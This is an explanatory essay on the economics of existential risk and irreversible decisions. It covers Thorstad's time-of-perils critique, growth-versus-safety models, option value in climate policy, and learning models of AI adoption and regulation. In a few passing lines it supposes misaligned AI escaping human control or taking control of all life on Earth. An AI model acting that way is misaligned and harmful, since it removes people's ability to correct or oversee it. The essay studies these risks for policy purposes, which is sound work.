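The philosopher David Thorstad uses this effect to challenge people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) sets out the argument, and he developed it in *High risk, low reward*, building on a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad uses 20 percent a century as a round figure for the pessimists' view.

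In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has value afterwards. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only 4 centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent a century.

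Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more risk, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor.

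Pessimism weakens the argument even more if we measure risk reduction in percentage points. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 percent a century than when it is 20 percent.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour prevention. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 50 centuries under linear growth and about 50,000 under quadratic growth. If every century has the same value, an action that cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a starting risk of 20 percent.

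Prevention still matters if this argument is right, because a century of human life is worth a great deal. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today alone may justify some of the work. He disputes the further claim that the length of the future makes prevention astronomically more valuable than other good causes.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the risk is high now but will soon be low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous stage of a civilisation the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century. Getting through this century is worth v + 999v, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × 0.2 × 1,000v, or 200 × f × v, which is two hundred times its value under constant risk.

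The value is this large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how many centuries of human life a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth, if the risk is 20 percent a century throughout the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
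| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If ten dangerous centuries lay ahead, humanity would have only an 11 percent chance of surviving them all, so making the first one safer would achieve much less.

Pessimists therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall. They think it is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, and future technology will presumably provide more. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this hope vague and doubts that greater wisdom would reduce the risk enough. For example, if countries united and began to weigh the interests of all humanity, the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to consider. Reducing the risk might then be twenty times as important to that government, but Thorstad thinks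 the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of all life on Earth. Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere, but they are many millennia in the future.

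Thorstad considers economic growth one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution first rises with income and then falls, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk would do the same.

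Thorstad replies that the largest risks grow with technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create new dangers. Technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send them towards it. Countries also have an incentive to leave safety spending to others. A contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the argument, added that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology, however rich people are.

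AI itself could also end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission because misaligned AI accounts for much of the risk that pessimists such as Ord fear. If humanity manages to build AI systems that are more capable than people and reliably do what people want, much of that risk will be over. Other dangers would remain, and a single authority might remove them but, like the world government in the bioweapons example, make the future much worse.

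Prevention can have a very high expected value even if the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely to be true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 percent after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent. A cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1, or about 21 times f × v. With only a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall, the multiple is still about 3. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but they don't seem strong enough to make its probability negligible.

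### Whether faster progress is safer

If humanity is in a time of perils, getting through it quickly might be safer than staying in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that contains only state risk. The hazard in any year depends on the level of technology, so the total hazard is the sum, over all levels, of the annual hazard at each level times the years spent there. Faster progress shortens the time at each level and so lowers the total, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one.

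If the total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because the current hazard continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions of the past century would presumably end in catastrophe.

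This model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology allows a maximum consumption of A, and the planner lets people consume a share x of it. The hazard is

h = h₀ × A^α × x^β

Both exponents are positive, so better technology raises the hazard and giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so society could make itself safer by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people are richer and have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Because the danger in this version comes from technology, they believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism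 of the earlier model.

In this model, the hazard can fall fast enough for long-run survival only if η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1. If η is exactly 1, as Stern assumed, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. The sum of those hazards is infinite, so catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In the paper's example, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the current hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technical progress raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips a decade in which the hazards add up to 1.1 percent.

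If rushing added about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of a dangerous advance, that extra step risk would cancel the small gain from the ten-year leap. The case for speeding up AI therefore depends heavily on whether haste makes each step more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ. Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly step risk by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so the total step risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed, as Jones assumes in two earlier models, one of them about AI. Acceleration then does not change the total. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, and when ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 30 percent.

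A planner who responds well to danger makes acceleration safer, because faster progress creates more danger at one time and the planner responds by spending more on safety. Once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which equals 5 with the values of β and η in the paper's example.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this result relies on safety measures that protect against many risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but laboratory safety equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A good training method may work for many systems, but someone still has to test each new one, and faster releases leave less time for testing.

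Acceleration can also be disastrous if safety improvements don't speed up too. In another example, the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that is inversely proportional to the square of time. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. AI would resemble this case if capabilities sped up while safety research and legislation took as many years as before. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that an AI's values could be locked in before people recognise the danger, so the extra spending on safety might never come.

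In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took this to mean that slowing technical progress usually makes civilisation less safe. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite when step risk rises more than in proportion to speed. The current rate could then be higher than the safest one.

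The argument also concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up vaccines while discouraging methods of engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. They add that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Slowing only AI is a separate choice, and its merits depend partly on which hazards continue during the delay.

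### When most of the AI hazard comes early

Suppose AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe over the next ten years, and that afterwards only Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year remains. Without further discounting, the future after that decade is worth about 1,000 years of welfare if humanity reaches it. Cutting the AI risk from 20 to 18 percent is therefore worth about 20 years of welfare.

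Suppose the same effort comes ten years later and cuts the following decade's risk by a tenth. That risk is only about 1 percent, so the cut is worth about 1 year of welfare, and there is only an 80 percent chance that anyone will be alive to make it. Early prevention is worth about 25 times as much as late prevention, provided the effort achieves the same proportional cut at both times. If nobody can alter the AI hazard, early prevention is worth nothing, however high the risk.

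The AI hazard also lowers the value of trajectory improvement, but only once. The chance of surviving the decade is 0.8, so benefits lose a fifth of their value whether they arrive in 20 years or 500.

Converting the 20 percent risk into a permanent discount rate of 2.2 percent a year would be a mistake. At that rate, a benefit in year 100 would keep only 11 percent of its value, and one in year 200 only 1 percent. With Stern's hazard added, a permanent gain of 1 unit a year starting in year 20 would be worth 27 units. If the AI hazard lasts only ten years, the same gain is worth 784 units.

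A high early risk therefore doesn't determine how to divide effort between prevention and trajectory improvement. If a future in which humanity survives is worth 100, lowering the risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 2. A reform that makes that future 5 percent better is worth 5 times the 0.8 chance of survival, or 4. If later hazards made the future a tenth as valuable, both figures would fall to a tenth and their ratio would stay the same.

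The AI hazard would compound if it became a lasting state risk. If dangerous AI systems remained easy to misuse and defences never caught up, a hazard of 2 percent a year could continue for generations. Distant benefits would then deserve a heavy discount, and prevention would still be valuable after the first decade. Some trajectory work, such as building institutions that can control the use of powerful AI, would also help prevent catastrophe, because it would lower the hazard in every later year.

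## Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

The calculations so far assume that the size of each risk is known. In practice, people expect to learn more about both climate change and AI, and they could wait to do so before paying for protection. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how the prospect of learning should affect irreversible decisions. They first concluded that it favours caution, but climate economists later pointed out that spending on protection is often irreversible too, which is a reason to wait.

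### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, whereas leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, sets out the argument as a two-period decision tree.

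Suppose building on the land now would earn 10 in the first period and 50 in the second, or 60 in total. If the land stays wild, it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing in the second period. Someone who has to decide for both periods today compares 60 with an average of 50, and builds. But suppose they will learn what the wild land is worth before the second period starts. Then they can leave it wild for now, keep it that way if it proves to be worth 100, and build for 50 if it proves worthless. That plan is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50, or 75, so they shouldn't build yet.

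The prospect of learning raises the value of leaving the land alone from 50 to 75. The difference of 25 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when information is still to come. It equals the chance that the land proves worthless as wilderness (0.5) times what building would then earn (50), and it doesn't depend on dislike of risk. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which is the net value of preserving. Here that is 15, because waiting is worth 75 and building at once is worth 60.

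The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion, that the prospect of learning favours caution, holds only under certain conditions. According to Mäler, these conditions are met when the choice is all or nothing, as in the land example, and in some cases where people can develop part of the land. They may not be met if people can pay to undo a change. If restoring each unit costs a fixed amount, the prospect of learning can justify either more or less development now. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about what uncertainty implies for greenhouse gas emissions.

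Often nobody knows whether a change is reversible. Mäler shows that the best amount of development is then less than would be right for a reversible change but more than would be right for a permanent one. This amount falls as the change becomes more likely to be permanent, even if no new information will arrive.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

In the climate version of this argument, emitting carbon dioxide corresponds to building on the land. Nobody can quickly take the gas back, so the prospect of learning more seems to call for deeper cuts now. But spending to cut emissions can be irreversible too. If a power company installs equipment to clean its exhaust and the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, the company can't get its money back.

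Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between irreversible harm and irreversible spending. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less than it otherwise would, to avoid damage it can't undo. But it may also want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck describes this as a tension between sunk costs and "sunk benefits", meaning permanent damage avoided.

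A numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how close the cases for acting now and for waiting can be. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. In ten years people will learn whether the annual harm per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, with both equally likely. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the policy's expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so adopting it today passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

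That test leaves out the option of waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm proves to be $30. Waiting would save an expected $1.33 billion of the policy's cost, because there is an even chance that the cost is never paid, and otherwise it is paid later. The extra pollution would do $1.24 billion of harm, so waiting is slightly better. The table gives these two figures, in billions of dollars, for the original example and three variations.

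| | Cost saved by waiting | Harm done by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Pollution disappears at 1% a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| 90% of the cost is recoverable | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |

Longer-lasting pollution favours early action, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. In the third row, the average harm is still $20, but greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, even though the worst outcome is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm proves high, society will adopt the policy whether it acts now or waits, so the best timing depends on how much it would regret having paid if the harm proves low. In the last row, society can cancel the policy after ten years and recover most of the money, so it has less to regret. On Pindyck's formula, acting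 now becomes the better choice once about three quarters of the cost is recoverable.

### Which effect is larger for the climate

Waiting is usually the better choice in models that leave out catastrophe. In Pindyck (1998), *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, society can adopt a policy at any time, and the harm from each ton of pollution drifts unpredictably from year to year. In one example, the policy is worth adopting at $16 of harm per ton if there is no uncertainty. With yearly fluctuations of about 20 percent, society should wait until the harm reaches $32, and with fluctuations of 40 percent, until it reaches about $60. Adopting the policy commits society to the full cost of a permanent cut, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

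*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) reviews the evidence for climate policy. In Kolstad's two-period model, either effect can be larger, depending on the expected benefit of abatement and on how fast greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere compared with how fast abatement equipment wears out. Kolstad also added learning to Nordhaus's DICE model and ran it over twenty decades. In that model, only the sunk cost of equipment mattered, because warming builds up so slowly that a society that has emitted too much can always compensate by emitting a little less later. Fisher and Narain (2003), using similar assumptions, also found that sunk investment had a much larger effect.

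These results are reasons to prefer flexible policies as well as smaller ones. Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more room to adjust.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph challenged economists who had used Arrow and Fisher's result to argue for stronger climate policy. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet Epstein's conditions, so his analysis can't settle whether learning favours caution. In a working-paper version, they added learning to an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information meant countries should cut emissions less now.

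The working paper compares the best level of abatement when people expect to learn with the best level when they don't, and the lower of those two levels can still be well above zero. Times Higher Education went further, reporting that, according to the new findings, cutting emissions would be economically damaging and increasing them might even be beneficial.

The possibility of catastrophe can reverse the result if pollution raises the hazard steeply enough, as it can in Clarke and Reed's model. Pindyck also describes a model by Tsur and Zemel in which disaster strikes when pollution reaches an unknown critical level. The best policy in that model is very cautious and keeps pollution within a fixed range. But these models start from an assumed risk of catastrophe, and in 2006 Pindyck found very little research on how likely one was. He concluded that economists could not yet say whether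 to cut emissions sharply at once or go slowly and learn more first.

### When irreversible harm is no reason to act early

According to Pindyck's review, irreversibility should change a decision only if the future is uncertain and the irreversibility limits what people would want to do later. People who knew all future costs and benefits could account for permanent harm in choosing the best plan today, and would never want to undo that plan. When costs and damages are both proportional to emissions, past emissions are a constraint only if people might one day want emissions below zero. If abatement gets disproportionately expensive as cuts deepen, people have a further reason to start early, because a modest cut now can avoid a much more expensive one later.

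Another condition concerns whether late action works. Suppose early action costs 2, is sunk, and fully prevents a loss of 20 that has a 30 percent chance of being real. People who wait will learn whether the danger is real. If it is, they take late action, which costs 5 and works with probability s. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × [5 + 20(1 − s)]

If late action always works (s = 1), waiting costs 1.5, which is less than the 2 that early action costs. If late action works 80 percent of the time (s = 0.8), waiting costs 2.7, so early action is better. Waiting is better only when s is above about 0.92.

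When s is 1, the term containing the loss disappears, so the size of the loss does not affect the choice. A permanent loss of 20 million is then no more reason to act early than a loss of 20. Irreversibility alone therefore gives no reason to hurry if people will learn of the danger in time and late action is certain to work. The choice then depends only on whether early action costs more than the cost of late action multiplied by the chance of needing it.

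If late action could fail, however, the size of the loss matters a great deal. The table shows how reliable late action must be for waiting to be the better choice, when early action still costs 2 and late action 5.

| Chance the danger is real | Loss | Waiting wins if late action works more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 92% of the time |
| 30% | 200 | 99.2% of the time |
| 30% | 2,000 | 99.9% of the time |
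| 1% | 2,000 | 90% of the time |

Early action is also better when the chance of danger is above 40 percent, even if late action never fails, because a greater than 40 percent chance of having to spend 5 later costs more on average than spending 2 now. If the chance is below 10 percent and the loss would be 20, early action isn't worth 2, because doing nothing would cost less on average.

Information can be very valuable in this example without being worth waiting for. Suppose s is 0.8. Someone who waited but learned nothing would do best never to act, at an expected cost of 6. Learning reduces that to 2.7, so the quasi-option value is 3.3. But acting early still costs only 2. A positive quasi-option value means that keeping a choice open is worth something, but people still have to compare it with what they might lose by waiting.

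### Applying the argument to AI

Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. A society that has warmed the planet too much can still adapt, cut emissions further or try to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but after extinction nobody is left to correct anything. A permanent loss of control to AI would be much the same, because people could no longer enforce a correction. If AI could cause either outcome, the argument for early action is stronger for AI than for climate.

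Kolstad's reason for waiting also applies poorly to AI. It depends on warming being gradual, so that one more year of emissions makes only a small difference. Another year of AI development might make an equally small difference, or it might include the training of the first system that can escape human control. If most of the danger comes from single events like this, people can't count on correcting a mistake by being slightly more careful the following year.

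Extinction would be permanent, but that doesn't show that late action would fail to prevent it. If a company finds a dangerous behaviour while testing a model and can withhold the model until it has a remedy, s may be close to 1. If the company has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, s is much lower because the company can't recall the copies. The case for early work is therefore strongest for dangers that people would notice only after a system was in wide use, or that would take longer to fix than the warning allowed. How soon reliable warnings would come is a separate, difficult question.

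The sunk costs also differ. Safety research is mostly sunk, because nobody can recover the researchers' time or the computing power if the danger turns out not to be real. But it costs little compared with the potential loss. In Pindyck's example, sunk cost mattered so much because the policy cost $2 billion and its expected benefits were only $2.5 billion. At a cost of 0.2 instead of 2, early action in the worked example would beat waiting even if late action always worked.

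The example favours early action by assuming that it always works, but research done before the dangerous systems exist may address the wrong problem. Suppose early action works with probability e, and that if it fails, people can still try late action with the usual chance of success. Early action is then worthwhile if e times the cost of waiting is more than the cost of acting early. If s is 0.8 and acting early costs 2, early action has to work at least 74 percent of the time. If it costs 0.2, about 7 percent is enough. Cheap research can therefore be worth doing early even if most of it fails, but an expensive early programme needs much better evidence that it will work.

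Society loses far more by deliberately slowing AI development than by funding research, because a slowdown delays the technology's benefits, but some of this loss is reversible. Pindyck notes that a policy's cost is partly recoverable if it is a stream of payments that can stop, and a slowdown fits that description fairly well. If the danger turns out not to be real, governments can lift the restrictions and avoid the remaining losses. They cannot restore what people lost in the meantime, including the lives of patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved.

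Suppose a slowdown costs 4 and prevents the same loss of 20. If none of the cost can be recovered, the slowdown is better than waiting only if late action works less than 58 percent of the time. The danger has a 70 percent chance of proving unreal. If people can recover half of the cost in that case, the slowdown's expected cost falls to 4 − 0.7 × 2, or 2.6. That is slightly below the cost of waiting if late action works 80 percent of the time, but above it if late action works 90 percent of the time. So a slowdown that governments can end early is easier to justify than a permanent one, for the same reason that Kolstad favoured a temporary carbon tax.

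The calculation depends on the assumption that governments would lift the restrictions. Pindyck thinks environmental policies are often irreversible in practice and gives the US Clean Air Act as an example. Adopting a major policy takes a large political effort, and so does changing it. Restrictions on AI could last long after the reason for them had gone, or they could collapse early and be hard to restore when needed. A slowdown might also let a less cautious competitor take the lead, and lifting the restrictions wouldn't necessarily regain it.

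### Precautions that are hard to undo

Some early precautions could do permanent harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. The paper also lists the creation of a permanent world government among the events that could cause value lock-in. A powerful authority set up to control AI could cause it too. Arrow and Fisher's argument is then a reason to hold back, because creating the authority is the irreversible step.

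Most of the damage comes from the world government being permanent. Suppose people would later learn for certain whether the bioweapons attack was coming, and could dissolve the government if it wasn't. Let the future be worth 100 without an attack, as before, and ignore any harm the government does before it dissolves. In the 1 percent of cases where the threat is real, people keep the government and the future is worth 95. In the other 99 percent, they dissolve it and the future is worth 100. The average is 99.95, compared with 99 with no world government and 95 with a permanent one.

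The option to dissolve the government turns a bad precaution into a good one only if people could actually use it. The officials who would have to give up power may not want to, and a government strong enough to stop every terrorist group could probably also stop its opponents. If d is the chance that an unneeded world government dissolves, the average value of the future is 95 + 4.95d. Creating the government is better than doing without it only if d is above about 81 percent.

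## What waiting teaches, and how soon

Waiting is only useful if people learn the truth while they can still act on it. In the examples so far, they learn it at a set time, after ten years in Pindyck's pollution example and before the second period in the others. Real evidence may come late or never settle the question, and how soon it comes depends on what produces it.

### Three ways to learn

Passive learning happens as time passes, whatever anyone does. Each year adds to the temperature record, for example. Active learning requires someone to produce the evidence, through research or a cautious trial such as releasing an AI model to a few hundred users. People can also learn by suffering harm, as when a plane crash exposes a design fault.

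Passive learning is a reason to postpone irreversible steps, because it requires only waiting. Active learning depends on research, and postponing the research postpones its findings, so it is a reason to start work early. Learning by suffering harm helps only if people survive the harm and can still change course.

In climate policy, "waiting" usually means postponing emissions cuts while emissions continue, but in economic models of AI it often means postponing the use of AI, which is the cautious choice. An argument for waiting in one field can therefore be an argument for precaution in the other.

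### How fast climate models expect people to learn

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) treats a cut in emissions as an investment that pays off most if the climate turns out to be fragile. Its model has decision dates in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. At each date after 2015, people receive good or bad news about how fragile the climate is, and by 2300 they know. The learning is passive, because the news comes on the same dates however much people emit or spend on research.

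The best carbon price in this model starts high, usually rises briefly and then falls, the opposite of Nordhaus's ramp. Part of the early price is an insurance premium against a fragile climate. The price falls because this premium shrinks as people learn, and because technical progress makes emissions cuts cheaper. Bad news does more damage if it arrives late, because a stronger policy then has less time to work.

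Delaying a carbon price is therefore very expensive. Without one for the first five years, people would need 11 percent more consumption in each of those years to be as well off as under the best policy. The figure rises to 23 percent a year for a ten-year delay and 36 percent for fifteen years. Because both the yearly loss and the number of years increase, the total loss grows roughly with the square of the delay. Daniel and colleagues put the cost of a ten-year delay at about $100 trillion. They stress that the results depend heavily on uncertain inputs, including how bad catastrophic warming would be.

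Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, dispute that the carbon price should fall over time. In their model, climate damage grows with the economy, which pushes the price up. When they made uncertainty decline as Daniel and colleagues had, the price still rose, but more slowly. It fell only when they also let people remove enough carbon from the air to reverse nearly all warming, and then only after 2200. They doubt that learning will reduce uncertainty about climate damage at all.

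The expected decline in uncertainty also weakened early policy in their model, so emissions were higher at first and the temperature settled almost half a degree higher. Ulph and Ulph's result also favored weaker early policy. But both teams recommend a substantial carbon price now, so their dispute about its later path matters little for the next few years.

### Catastrophes that begin unseen

Daniel and colleagues assume that useful news arrives on a fixed schedule. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a case in which the only clear news is the catastrophe itself. One of their examples is the Greenland ice sheet, which would melt much faster above some unknown temperature, though the effect would take a long time to appear. The world may have crossed that threshold in the 1970s, or may not have reached it yet.

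In Liski and Salanié's model, each new high in temperature, or in whatever else causes the danger, is an experiment. If it crosses the threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, but nobody sees this happen until the catastrophe strikes after a random delay. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the chance that earlier experiments have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has struck yet.

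For a single experiment, let F be the chance that it crossed the threshold, and let a be the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe strikes. After t quiet years, the legacy is

F × e^(−at) / (1 − F + F × e^(−at))

The numerator is the chance that the experiment triggered a catastrophe that has not struck yet. The denominator is the total chance of t quiet years, whether or not the experiment crossed the threshold. The table shows the legacy of an experiment that had a 30 percent chance of crossing it.

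| Average delay | After 5 quiet years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 20 years | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| 100 years | 29% | 28% | 26% |

Five years without harm are strong evidence of safety if harm usually appears within two years, but almost no evidence if it usually takes a century, because people would then expect five years without harm whether or not the danger was real.

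The legacy also depends on the pace of experiments. Suppose ten steps each add 3 percentage points to the chance of having crossed the threshold, and the average delay is 20 years. If people take one step every decade, the legacy just after the last step is about 10 percent. If they take one every year, it is 26 percent, because they have had less time to see what the recent steps did. AI companies release new models every few months, so most of their experiments are recent.

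The best response to a high legacy depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would, a planner who fears that a catastrophe is already on its way should retreat first. Liski and Salanié compare this planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and can still head for the shore before it breaks. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner can advance again, in some cases beyond the earlier peak. Experimentation can therefore stop and later resume even if the planner's values stay the same.

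If pulling back would barely reduce the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious. The catastrophe is probably coming anyway, so the planner enjoys the benefits while they last. This conclusion assumes that nobody can cancel a catastrophe once it has been triggered. That may be true of an ice sheet, but a developer who finds a hidden fault in an AI system may be able to repair it or switch the system off. In that case, looking for such faults is worth much more than counting the years that pass without a catastrophe.

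### Two models of learning about AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the idea that "no news is good news" to AI adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If so, the disaster strikes at a random time, and some of the sectors using the technology will be unable to give it up.

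In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to strike. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and the formula for the legacy above gives the size of the change. The chance is still 16 percent after 5 quiet years, then falls to 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

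A sector should adopt the technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Sectors where misuse would do little damage therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent.

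In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Also, when most of the benefits lie in a rapidly growing future, a short delay gives up little by comparison.

These long delays depend on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman start the two technologies at equal quality, so switching brings no gain at first. By their formula, no sector adopts the faster-improving version for about 9 years, or the slower-improving one for about 18. An AI that was already much better than the old technology would justify earlier adoption. They also note that adoption could be faster if regulation prevented misuse.

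Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that learning is passive. Society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does, so delaying adoption loses no information. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and point out that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or help people learn.

Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans contrasts "lab learning", which doesn't require anyone to adopt AI, with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show up.

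Suppose using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 40 percent chance of also doing harm of 3. The expected result is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so nobody should adopt AI if they would learn nothing from using it. But suppose full adoption would reveal by the end of the period whether AI is safe, and people could stop if it isn't. There is a 60 percent chance that it is safe and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period. If that period counts for 10 percent less, this chance is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 today. The total is −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34, so adopting AI now is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

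Good enough laboratory tests reverse this. If people wait one period while researchers test the technology, they avoid the initial loss of 0.2. With these numbers, waiting is better if the tests detect a real harm more than 72 percent of the time.

Whether people can stop using AI also matters. If they can't, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious than one who expects to learn nothing. A mildly pessimistic planner may still want a small trial, because it could show that wider use is safe.

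Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. For those, the case for early use is fairly strong, because society can observe the harm and respond. The argument doesn't extend to extinction, because society would learn about that harm by suffering it, and there would be no second period in which to benefit from what it learned.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

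*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. Both the firm and its regulator learn as the technology grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm also takes more risk than is best for society, because it bears less of the harm or receives an especially large share of the gains.

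They recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of the technology and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. It sets the cap by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The firm may scale up more slowly than this, but not faster.

Within the model's assumptions, this limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If the firm has no extra information and always goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what it would have chosen for itself. If the firm goes more slowly, waiting to learn more must seem worthwhile even to a firm that likes risk, and society has at least as much reason to want the slower pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the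 regulator would never later want to replace.

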